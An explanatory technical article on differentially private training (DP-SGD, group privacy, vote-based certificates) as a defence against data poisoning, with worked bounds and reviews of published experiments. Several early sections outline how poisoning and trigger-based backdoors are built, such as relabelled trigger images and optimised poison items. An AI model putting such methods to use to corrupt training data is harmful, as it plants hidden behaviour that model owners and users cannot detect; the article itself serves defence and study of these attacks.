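# Differentially private training of neural networks as a defence against data poisoning

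## Data poisoning, differential privacy and how the two are connected

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record in the input to a randomised computation can change the probability of any outcome only by a set amount. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for databases such as a hospital's admission records, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to keep models from leaking their training data.

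Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can change the model, whether or not that example is malicious. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proposed private training as a general defence for this reason. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists it among the mitigations for some kinds of poisoning but warns that it may reduce accuracy.

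### What poisoners do

Poisoning is practical because people who build models use data from strangers. An outsider can leave corrupted data on the web for a scraper to collect, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of SpamBayes, an email filter that learned which words mark a message as spam. An attacker sends spam containing many words from legitimate email. After training on it, the filter associates those words with spam and starts filtering out the user's legitimate email.

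Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an attack by Biggio and colleagues on a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, in which one poisoned example raised the error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attackers had to know the training data and the algorithm to find that example. Cruder methods, such as flipping labels at random, may need to alter a large share of the training set.

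Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs without changing its other predictions. Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, used one of the simplest versions. They took one test image from a collection of handwritten 3s and 5s, gave it the wrong label, and swapped five copies of it into the training set. An attacker who cannot control the labels needs a subtler method. Goldblum and colleagues describe one that alters an ordinary image almost imperceptibly until the network's internal features for it nearly match those of the target. A human labeller gives the altered image its correct label, and the network extends that label to the target.

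A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that identified a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carried a special sticker. In their scenario a dishonest contractor trains the network, but an attacker who controls only some of the training data can also plant a backdoor. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the attacker usually adds the trigger to some training images and labels them all with the class they want the network to predict. The network learns to associate the trigger with that class. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Indiscriminate poisoning is easier to notice because it lowers the accuracy that a model's owner already monitors.

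In most of this research, the attacker can influence the model only through its training data. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical attacker, who cannot directly change the model's weights or the training procedure but decides how many poisoned examples to insert, and whether to insert them at the start or later, when the owner updates a trained model.

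Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model and the algorithm. A black-box attacker lacks some or all of this, and typically trains a substitute model on similar data, crafts the poison against that model, and hopes it also works on the target. White-box attackers are less realistic, but defences should be tested against them, because a defence that works only while the attacker doesn't understand it offers little protection. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the full training set, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its random noise, and who can change any k examples. Their defence depends entirely on the attacker not knowing the noise actually drawn.

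### The guarantee

Let M be a randomised training procedure that takes a data set and returns a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any set of models that an attacker or a defender might care about, such as all the models that read a certain stop sign as a speed limit. The inequality then limits how much more likely training is to produce such a model when one example changes. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, it also limits how much less likely training is to produce one.

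The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the probability can grow by about a tenth, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000, which for most purposes is no limit at all. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) note in *How to DP-fy ML* that database queries typically use an ε below one, while people training deep networks usually accept values up to about 10. The second number, δ, is roughly the probability with which the guarantee set by ε alone is allowed to fail. The usual advice is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of training examples.

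The probabilities are taken only over the randomness of training: the random starting weights, the random choice of batches and the added noise. D and D′ are fixed, and their records can be anything, so the inequality holds even when an adversary chooses them. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) explicitly allows for an adversary who controls all the training data except the one protected record. The guarantee applies to repeated training runs, not to any one finished model, which either has the backdoor or does not. If someone trained the same network a thousand times on the same poisoned data, with fresh random numbers each time, differential privacy would limit the share of runs that came out the way the attacker hoped.

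"Differ in one example" can mean that one data set has an extra example or that one example has been replaced by another, and the difference matters when comparing numbers across papers. Ponomareva and colleagues count the guarantee for replacement as roughly twice as strong at the same ε, since a replacement is a removal plus an addition. A poisoner who overwrites ten records has therefore made ten changes if replacements are counted, or twenty if additions and removals are counted separately.

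### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which a change of the weights would increase the error fastest), moves the weights a little the opposite way, and repeats. DP-SGD is the private version. Abadi and colleagues gave it the form now in general use, and the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) still treats it as the primary way to train deep networks privately. One step goes like this:

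1. Sample a batch at random. With N examples in the training set and a batch of expected size L, each example enters with probability L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C, the clipping norm. A gradient g becomes g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so a short one passes unchanged and a long one shrinks to length C while keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
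5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. Here σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by L and move the weights a small step against the result.

In DP-SGD, clipping limits the influence of each example. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a poisoned example whose gradient has length 50 contributes no more to the update than one whose gradient has length 1. Engineers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they usually clip the batch average, and one very large gradient can still set the direction of that average. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately, which also makes it slow.

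The noise is what makes a proof possible. Adding or removing an example shifts the clipped sum by at most C, and noise of standard deviation σC blurs a shift of that size, so that an observer of the noisy sum cannot be sure whether the example was there. Take the noise away and the blur goes with it. Two data sets that differ in one example then give two slightly different sums, and possibly two models that an observer can tell apart with certainty, so no finite ε holds. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, are explicit that clipping gives no formal privacy on its own. Noise without clipping fails as well, since a gradient can have any length and no fixed amount of noise would cover it. (Whether clipping by itself helps against real attacks is a separate matter. There is evidence that it often does.)

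Training repeats the step thousands of times, and each repetition uses some of the privacy budget. A procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the total, and the resulting ε depends on how tight its bounds are. For the same training configuration (batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps), Abadi and colleagues got ε ≈ 1.26 with their new method and ε ≈ 9.34 with the best general theorem available before it. A model's reported ε is therefore a proven upper limit, and the model's true sensitivity to one example may be lower.

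Simpler models, such as logistic regression, can be trained privately without DP-SGD, by adding noise to the function that training minimises (objective perturbation) or to the finished weights (output perturbation). The privacy proofs for these methods generally need a convex error function, one with a single valley, which deep networks do not have. Some of the early poisoning experiments used these methods.

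### From one changed example to k

Real poisoners seldom stop at one example. Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that follows when k examples change at once, and its proof is short. Line up a chain of data sets from D to D′, each differing from the next in one example, and apply the definition k times. The factor e^ε multiplies at each link. So do the δ terms already collected, which therefore sum to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). The result, in the form that Jagielski and colleagues use, is

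Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

To apply this to poisoning, let D be the poisoned data, D′ the clean data, and S the set of models that do what the attacker wants. The left side is then the attacker's probability of success. The right side is the probability that training on the clean data would produce a model in S anyway, multiplied by a factor that depends on k. The inequality holds however the attacker chose the k examples, so it covers label flipping, imperceptible changes to pictures, triggers, and attacks not yet invented. Few other defences against poisoning offer such a general guarantee, and Ma and colleagues used the inequality to derive the first explicit limit on an attacker's success.

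The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of poisoned examples grows. Suppose private training on clean data misreads a certain stop sign in 1% of runs, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One poisoned example can raise that rate to at most 2.7%, three to about 20%, and four to about 55%. With five, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the attack. At ε = 8, this happens with a single poisoned example. δ also grows with the number of examples. Ponomareva and colleagues start with ε = 2 and a very small δ of 10⁻²⁴. For a group of 20 examples, a slightly looser formula gives ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Had δ started at an ordinary value such as 10⁻⁵, there would be no guarantee left. A poisoner who controls 1% of a training set of 50,000 images controls 500 examples, far more than in any of these calculations.

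### How to tell whether a defence works

For targeted and backdoor attacks, the main measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted or triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. The group-privacy inequality holds for each input separately, so it also holds for the average over inputs, which is the expected success rate over training runs. For indiscriminate attacks, the damage is the loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues measure this by the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy of the clean model. They count a targeted attack as a success only if this drop stays below 0.05.

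Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary inputs, must be reported alongside these figures, because a low attack success rate may only mean that the network has learned little. At ε = 0, the training procedure must ignore its data altogether, so the model is immune to every poisoning attack but useless. Realistic budgets cause a milder version of this problem, because clipping and noise make it harder to learn from honest examples too.

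The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model misclassifies a target image in 2% of training runs on clean data and 50% on poisoned data, while a private model misclassifies it in 48% of clean runs and 53% of poisoned ones. Compared with the same private model trained on clean data, the poisoned private model is wrong only five points more often, so the attack achieved little. Compared with an ordinary model trained on the same poisoned data, it is wrong three points more often, so private training made the result slightly worse. Both comparisons are correct, but the proofs concern only the first, since the right-hand side of the inequality is always the private model on clean data. As Oprea and Jagielski put it, if the model gets a point wrong, it doesn't matter whether poisoning or privacy was to blame, so someone deciding whether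 to adopt private training as a defence needs the second comparison.

Their own measure, vulnerability, compares the defended model with an ordinary, undefended one. It takes the harm to the defended model trained on poisoned data, subtracts the harm to an undefended model trained on clean data, and divides the result by the harm that poisoning does to the undefended model. A score of 0 means that the defence has undone the attack, 1 means that it made no difference, and anything above 1 means that the defender would have done better without it. The invented case above scores 51/48, or about 1.06. They also measure "friendly fire", the probability that the defence raises the error on some group of inputs by more than a chosen threshold, whether or not anyone has attacked.

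A proof limits what any attacker could achieve, while an experiment measures only what one particular attack did achieve, and a better attack might do more. In 2019, Ma and colleagues found that their attacks achieved far less than the proven bound allows. A year later, Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD weakened several attacks even at settings where its privacy guarantee was close to meaningless. How large is this gap between measured and provable robustness, and does it come from weak attacks, loose bounds, or an effect of clipping and noise on training that the privacy guarantee doesn't capture?

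## The first proof, and attacks that fell short of its limit

Researchers knew that differential privacy limits manipulation well before anyone proved it for poisoned training data. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that bidders in a differentially private auction have little to gain by lying, even if several of them collude. A 2017 blog post, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, argued informally that an attacker who controls a single input to a private algorithm cannot change its output much. Ma and colleagues then proved a limit on the damage that holds for any number of changes to the training data and almost any measure of damage. They also attacked private learners to see how close a poisoner could get to that limit.

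### The attacker's problem

Ma and colleagues score the attacker's work with a cost C, a number for each finished model that is low when the model is what the attacker wants. Training is random, so the attacker can choose the data but not the model that comes out. The best available strategy is to make the average cost over the training noise as small as possible. Call that average J. The attacker's problem is then to

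minimise J(poisoned) over all data sets that differ from the clean one in at most k items.

Changing an item, adding one and deleting one each count as one difference.

The paper gives three examples of a cost. In a parameter-targeting attack, the cost is half the squared distance between the trained weights and the attacker's target weights. In a label-targeting attack, it is the model's average error on some chosen inputs, measured against the labels the attacker wants. A label-aversion attack only tries to make the model wrong about those inputs, so its cost is minus the average error against the true labels. The theorem treats costs that are never negative, as in the first two attacks, separately from costs that are never positive, as in label aversion.

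### The proof

Start with a cost that is never negative, pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and one changed item. Pick any threshold a. The models whose cost exceeds a form a set, and the privacy guarantee covers every set of models, so

Pr[cost > a on clean data] ≤ e^ε · Pr[cost > a on poisoned data].

This holds for every a at once. The average of a non-negative random number equals the area under the curve that plots, for each a, the probability of exceeding a. Adding up both sides over all thresholds therefore turns probabilities into averages: J(clean) ≤ e^ε · J(poisoned), or

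J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(clean).

Repeating this for k changed items, as in the proof of group privacy, gives

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

If the clean cost is above zero, no attacker can reduce the cost to zero, however many items they change. For a cost that is never positive, the same argument gives J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) · J(clean), so the attacker can make the cost more negative by a factor of at most e^ε per item changed. In both cases, J(clean) is the cost when the same private learner trains on clean data, a baseline that Oprea and Jagielski later challenged.

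The theorem also implies that an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε items, rounded up, to divide a non-negative cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 7 items to halve the cost and 47 to cut it to a hundredth. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 5. For a given ε, the bound does not depend on the size of the training set, so it is the same for a thousand clean examples as for a billion. A large data set helps only indirectly, because its owner can usually use a smaller ε without losing too much accuracy.

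DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which changes the result. Suppose no model can have a cost above some maximum B. Summing the extra δ over all thresholds from 0 to B adds Bδ to the one-item inequality, so J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − Bδ). Repeating this k times gives

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(clean) + A) − A, where A = Bδ/(e^ε − 1).

The first term is multiplied by e^(−kε), so it shrinks as k grows, while the A subtracted at the end stays the same. At some finite k the first term always falls below A. The right-hand side is then negative, and the inequality adds nothing to the fact that the cost cannot be below zero. The proof therefore no longer rules out complete success by an attacker with k items, though it doesn't show that such success is possible.

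For costs that are never positive, the formula becomes J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) · (J(clean) − A) + A. (Three equations in the full paper's proof of this have a stray minus sign in the exponent, but the theorem as stated is right.)

### A worked example

The private model in the earlier example misreads a certain stop sign in 1% of clean training runs, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose the cost is 1 if the finished model reads the sign correctly and 0 if it doesn't. J is then 1 minus the attack success rate, J(clean) is 0.99, and B is 1. The correction A is 0.00001/1.718, or about 0.0000058.

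With one poisoned example, J(poisoned) is at least 0.3679 × 0.9900058 − 0.0000058 = 0.364, so the attack can succeed in at most 63.6% of runs. This bound is correct but very weak, because it limits only how much the poisoned example can reduce the attacker's failure rate. That rate starts at 99%, and even after dividing it by 2.7, the attack could still succeed in most runs.

The attacker's successes start at only 1%, so it is better to limit those directly. Let the cost be minus the success rate, which is never positive. The other formula then becomes

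success rate ≤ e^k · (0.01 + 0.0000058) − 0.0000058.

This is the earlier group-privacy calculation in another form. Four poisoned examples, for instance, give 54.6 × 0.0100058 − 0.0000058, or 54.6%, and a fifth takes the result past 100%. Both limits apply to the same attack, so a defender can always use the smaller one:

| Poisoned examples | Limit from counting successes | Limit from counting failures | Best proven limit |
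|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 63.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 86.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 54.6% |
| 5 | none | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 12 | none | 99.99997% | 99.99997% |
| 13 | none | none | none |

At the thirteenth example, 0.99 × e^(−13) is about 0.0000022, which is less than the 0.0000058 to be subtracted, so the last limit disappears. For practical purposes, the protection ended after the fourth example. A privacy budget one tenth the size extends the protection to roughly ten times as many examples. At ε = 0.1, with the same δ and 1% starting rate, counting successes gives a limit below 100% for up to 45 poisoned examples.

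### Could a better proof give a stronger limit?

The proof's limit cannot be tightened without using more information about the learner. Suppose a mail provider blocks a sender when the number of complaints, plus some random noise, passes a threshold. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential curve) with scale 1/ε, the rule is ε-differentially private, because adding or removing one complaint changes the count by one. With ε = 1 and a threshold 3.91 complaints above the honest count, the provider blocks an innocent sender 1% of the time.

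Three false complaints raise this to 20.1%, exactly the theorem's limit. Four raise it to 54.2%, against a limit of 54.6%, and five to 83%, against 99.3%. So the limit is almost exact for at least one private procedure, and no stronger limit can hold for all of them. But the complaint counter is about as easy to poison as a private procedure can be, because every false complaint moves the count directly towards the attacker's goal. In a trained classifier, a planted example competes with all the others and may move the model in a direction that hardly helps the attacker.

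### Building the attacks

Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner, objective perturbation (noise in the training objective) and output perturbation (noise in the finished weights). They tested each with logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalises large weights. All of these models are convex with a handful of weights, and none is a neural network or uses DP-SGD.

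Convexity makes the attack possible to compute. A convex learner ends at the one point where the gradient of its training objective is zero. If an attacker slightly changes one training item z, the weights θ move to the new point where the gradient is zero. Writing f(θ, z) for the gradient, the rate at which the weights change with the item is −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂z. Multiplying this rate by the slope of the cost shows the attacker which way to move the item. At each step, the attacker draws fresh noise and moves the item slightly in that direction, which amounts to stochastic gradient descent on the training data instead of the weights. The attacker then pulls the items back within the range that private learners assume (features of length at most 1, labels between −1 and 1), so that no poisoned item stands out by its size.

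The attacker must also decide which k items to poison, and trying every combination would take far too long. Shallow selection picks the k items for which a small change would initially lower the attacker's objective function fastest. Deep selection first runs a trial attack that can alter every item, with a penalty for each alteration, then picks the k items that changed most. Either method can account for the privacy noise, or ignore the noise and attack the ordinary learner as a stand-in, which gives four attacks. Deep selection against the private learner generally worked best.

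### What the attacks achieved

The attacks worked as intended on synthetic data with ε = 0.1. In the first test, the attack could move all 21 points on a line. It swapped the positions of the two classes, and the trained model had them reversed. The second test used 317 points in a disc, divided by a diagonal boundary that the attacker wanted to make vertical. An ordinary logistic regression had weights of (1.86, 1.85) when trained on the clean points and (2.21, 0.04) when trained on the poisoned ones, against the attacker's target of (2.6, 0). The attack did not simply copy points that already had the vertical boundary, because the attacker's cost function would then have been about twice as high once the noise was taken into account.

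Poisoning ten of the 317 items achieved little. The parameter-targeting cost was 3.43, compared with 1.20 when the attacker controlled every item, and the label-targeting cost was 0.49, compared with 0.32. The cost fell steadily as the number of poisoned items rose from 20 to 100. Ma and colleagues estimated each cost by training the private learner 2,000 times, with new noise each time.

Ma and colleagues then tested their attacks on two real data sets. The vertebral-column data describe 310 orthopaedic patients by six measurements, and a logistic regression with ε = 0.1 learned to tell abnormal spines from normal ones. The attacker picked a patient with an abnormal spine and tried to have the ten most similar abnormal patients classified as normal, altering the measurements of up to 100 patients but none of the diagnoses. Against both objective and output perturbation, the attack brought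 the average error, measured against the false labels, below 0.69. A model that rates both classes equally likely has an error of 0.69, so the poisoned models on average rated the ten patients as more likely normal than abnormal. They counted this as a success, though one can't tell from an average error in how many training runs the ten patients were misclassified.

The other data set contains eleven measurements and a quality score for each of 1,598 red wines. The learner was a ridge regression with ε = 1, and the attacker wanted it to give one of the worst wines a top score. Poisoning 100 wines, 6.3% of the data, considerably reduced the attack cost under both kinds of perturbation.

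### The first sighting of the gap

In all these experiments, even the best attack stayed well short of the theoretical limit. Ma and colleagues wrote that privacy seemed to be a "substantially stronger defense in practice than in theory".

That is a fair description, but most of these experiments could hardly have come out otherwise. With 100 poisoned items in the wine data at ε = 1, the theorem allows the attacker to reduce the cost to e^(−100) of its clean value, or about 4 × 10^(−44), so any attack that leaves a measurable cost falls short of the limit. In the patient data, at ε = 0.1, the limit drops from 14% of the clean cost with 20 poisoned items to 0.005% with 100. The run with ten of the 317 synthetic points is more informative because the theorem allows the attacker to cut a non-negative cost by at most 63%. Ma and colleagues report that ten items did not reduce the cost significantly.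 They did not try one to five poisoned examples at ε = 1, where the theorem would have put a meaningful limit on a rare failure like the misread stop sign.

Ma and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. One is that the theorem is based only on the privacy guarantee, not on how the learner works. Results on the synthetic data support this. An attacker who controlled all 317 training points still could not get the label-targeting cost below 0.32, although the theorem's lower limit was roughly a hundred-trillionth of the clean cost. A shortage of poison is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, the cost stayed high because the learner penalises large weights and accepts only items of limited length, which keeps its weights too small for the error to vanish, whatever the data.

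The other reason is that the attacks may have been too weak. Gradient descent can stop at a mediocre solution, and both ways of choosing items are rules of thumb. The experiments don't rule out that a cleverer attacker with ten items might have done much better. The attacks did improve as privacy weakened. With 100 poisoned points, the cost moved towards the theoretical limit as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. For a non-negative cost, that limit is practically zero over the whole range, so the gap narrowed because the attacker could achieve more with less noise.

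Later work also sought tighter guarantees through the privacy accounting. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, replaced the single pair (ε, δ) with a whole curve of such pairs. Neural networks were the larger omission. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) called the 2019 bound loose and pointed out that Ma and colleagues had not examined what it means for deep networks trained with DP-SGD, or for practical attacks such as backdoors.

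## Certificates computed from the noise in DP-SGD

The group-privacy limit depends only on a training run's ε and δ. Anyone who trains a network with DP-SGD also knows the shape and size of the noise and how often each example enters a batch. Proofs that use these details guarantee robustness to more poisoned examples, and they hold for deep networks.

### What one pair of numbers leaves out

Take the stop-sign example again, with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a 1% error rate on clean data. Suppose the whole run behaves like a single Gaussian mechanism, which computes one number, adds bell-shaped noise and publishes the result. Changing one training example moves the centre of the bell curve by at most μ standard deviations. For such a mechanism,

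δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the solution is μ ≈ 0.268.

Changing k examples moves the centre at most k times as far. The attacker does best if all the models that misread the sign lie at the end of the curve towards which the centre moves. A 1% success rate on clean data puts the edge of that region 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so

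success rate ≤ Φ(kμ − 2.33).

One poisoned example can raise the rate to at most 2.0%, three to 6.4%, four to 10.5%, five to 16% and ten to 64%. Plain group privacy gave limits of 54.6% for four examples and 99.3% for five. The new limit reaches 95% at about fifteen examples.

Group privacy gives a weaker certificate because it assumes that each changed example can shift an output's probability by the full factor of e^ε. For the complaint counter with Laplace noise, that assumption was almost exactly right. With Gaussian noise at μ = 0.268, the ratio between the two probabilities reaches e in only about one run in 6,000, and it is typically within about 30% of 1. The pair (ε, δ) = (1, 10⁻⁵) describes that rare extreme, so multiplying ε by k exaggerates what k examples can do. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, argues for reporting μ instead, since a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 can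 be less private than one with ε = 8 if the two use different values of δ.

DP-SGD samples its batches at random, so it is not exactly one Gaussian mechanism, and these percentages are approximations. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, computed the exact guarantee for groups, using 2,000 steps with batches of 1% of CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs). The true ε grew almost in proportion to the size of the group, even as it approached 50, while the ε from the standard conversion grew exponentially. At σ = 1, one widely used software library reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, found that this kind of direct analysis could cut the noise needed to protect a group by more than a factor of ten in several practical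 settings.

### Certifying a prediction by vote

A limit on the success rate describes what would happen over many training runs, while a pointwise certificate proves that no attacker who changes up to r training examples could alter the class predicted for a particular input.

A single DP-SGD model cannot have such a certificate, since an unlucky draw of the noise could produce almost any model. The solution is to train many private models on the same data, each with fresh random numbers, and let them vote. Differential privacy limits how much poisoning can change each class's expected share of the vote. If the leading class's lowest possible share is still above the runner-up's highest possible share, the majority cannot change. In the stop-sign example, the correct reading starts with 99% of the vote. The Gaussian calculation guarantees that it keeps its majority with up to eight changed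 examples, while plain group privacy guarantees this for up to three.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, built certificates this way for image classifiers. They assumed a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power who can add, delete or alter examples, with an alteration counting as two changes. They trained 1,000 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, its equivalent for clothing. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500, each on a subset of 10,000 images. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) built certificates the same way for federated learning, counting dishonest users instead of examples.

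For each test image, they counted the votes and computed a lower limit on the winner's true share and an upper limit on the runner-up's, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. They then searched for the largest r at which the winner was still safe. They also tried averaging the networks' confidence scores instead of counting votes, which gave larger certificates for images that were very easy for the networks to classify and smaller ones for moderately easy images.

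The usual measure is certified accuracy at r, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies against at least r changes. On Fashion-MNIST, Liu and colleagues reported 52.21% at r = 80, while no rival method exceeded 27.23%.

That result relied on a faulty step. Liu and colleagues measured privacy loss with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits an average of powers of the probability ratio. To extend it from one changed example to r, they replaced q, the chance that a batch contains a given example, with 1 − (1 − q)^r, the chance that it contains at least one of the r. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* pointed out that a batch can contain several changed examples, which together can move the sum of gradients by up to r clipping norms. The 2023 formula allowed for only one clipping norm,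 so even poison that filled every batch would have had no more influence on a step than a single example.

The 2026 paper's corrected formula keeps the new sampling probability and divides the noise multiplier by r. The formula is valid but very pessimistic, because it assumes that every batch with at least one changed example contains all of them. With 80 changes to a set of 60,000 images and batches of 128, about 16% of batches contain at least one changed example, but only 1.3% contain more than one. The formula assumes that all 80 appear together in that 16% of batches, which is far too much influence for any certificate to hold.

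The original mistake may have been small in practice. The 2023 formula understates the influence of 80 changes by about a tenth, according to a rough Gaussian calculation at σ = 3. An exact analysis might therefore restore much of the 52%, but the published proof does not support that figure.

### Using the whole privacy profile

The 2026 paper avoids both errors by using a privacy profile, the curve of (ε, δ) pairs that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The most useful point on this curve for certifying a prediction is often too weak to be acceptable as a privacy guarantee.

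In the stop-sign calculation, for instance, the profile for five poisoned examples includes the pair ε = 2.22, δ = 0.07. This pair gives a limit of e^2.22 × 1% + 7%, or about 16%, which is the lowest from any point on the curve, although a 7% chance of failure would be unacceptable for hospital records. Plain group privacy fixes ε at 5, which is too large to give a useful limit here.

To certify a prediction, let p₁ be the lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote and p₂ the upper limit on the runner-up's. The prediction is safe if

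max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

Both terms come from rearranging the definition of differential privacy. The winner's share after poisoning, p₁′, must satisfy p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₁′ + δ(ε), so p₁′ is at least e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)). This holds for every ε, so the defender can use the value that gives the highest lower bound. Applying the same argument to all the votes that do not go to the runner-up gives the second term. If the two lower bounds add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. ε can be negative or positive, which covers both ways of limiting the attacker in the earlier example, counting successes and counting failures.

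An attacker with R changes can split them into r₊ additions and r₋ deletions. The paper computes a separate profile for each of the R + 1 possible splits and requires the prediction to pass the test for every one. Combining the splits into one profile would be simpler but would weaken the guarantee, because the combined profile takes the largest δ from any split at each ε. The defender would then be guarding against an attacker who mostly adds examples at one ε and mostly deletes them at another, which no real attacker could do.

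### One training step, then thousands

To compute a profile, the paper replaces each step of DP-SGD with a pair of simple distributions that are at least as easy to tell apart as the step's results on the two data sets. This is called a dominating pair. With γ for the chance that an example enters a batch, and distances measured in clipping norms, the pair is

P = Σᵢ Pr[Binomial(r₋, γ) = i] · N(i, σ²),

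Q = Σⱼ Pr[Binomial(r₊, γ) = j] · N(−j, σ²),

where N(m, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. P describes the original data and Q the poisoned data. A batch from the original data may contain i of the examples that the attacker deletes, and in the worst case each has a gradient of full length pointing the same way, so together they move the sum by i. A batch from the poisoned data may contain j of the planted examples, which in the worst case all push the opposite way. The binomial weights account for how many changed examples actually arrive together, which Liu and colleagues left out.

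Ganesh had derived the same mixtures for attackers who only add or only delete examples, and constructed a training problem that matches this pair exactly, which shows that no better pair exists. In that problem, every planted example always has a gradient of full length in one direction, and an observer sees the model after every step. Although a poisoner usually cares only about the finished model, Ganesh conjectured that hiding the intermediate models makes little or no difference for general nonconvex problems such as deep networks. The gradient condition seems less realistic, because a planted example's gradient usually shrinks once a real network has learned the example.

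The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its result under the two data sets. Losses add up over the steps, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the distributions for the individual steps. No convenient formula exists for these mixtures, but a computer can round the losses to a fine grid and combine thousands of steps. The paper uses Google's differential privacy library, which gives an upper bound on the resulting profile, so the certificate remains valid despite the rounding.

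Composition is also the reason the paper uses profiles. Earlier researchers had linked certificates to the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections when an observer tries to tell the two data sets apart. In theory, this view (the "primal" in the paper's title) contains the same information as the profile, or "dual". But it gives no practical way to combine different kinds of noise, such as subsampled noise in training and ordinary Gaussian noise on a test image.

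### How many changes the certificates cover

The paper's experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network, fine-tuned on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for eight epochs (passes through the data) with σ = 3, C = 1 and batches of 128. Privacy profiles gave higher certified accuracy than the Rényi method. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, so the certificates don't cover poison in that data.

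These settings determine roughly how much poison a certificate can cover. Eight epochs on CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps. According to the paper, at this noise level a step on a sampled batch behaves much like adding ordinary Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ, about 1,170 clipping norms. Changing one example gives a μ of about 0.05 over the whole run.

Suppose 1,000 models all give the same answer for an image. At 99.9% confidence, the true share of models that would give it is at least 99.3%, which is 2.46 standard deviations above an even split. Dividing 2.46 by μ gives a maximum of about 50 changed examples for CIFAR-10, or 0.1% of the training set, and about 54 for MNIST. If the lower limit on that share were 90%, a CIFAR-10 image would be safe against about 26 changes.

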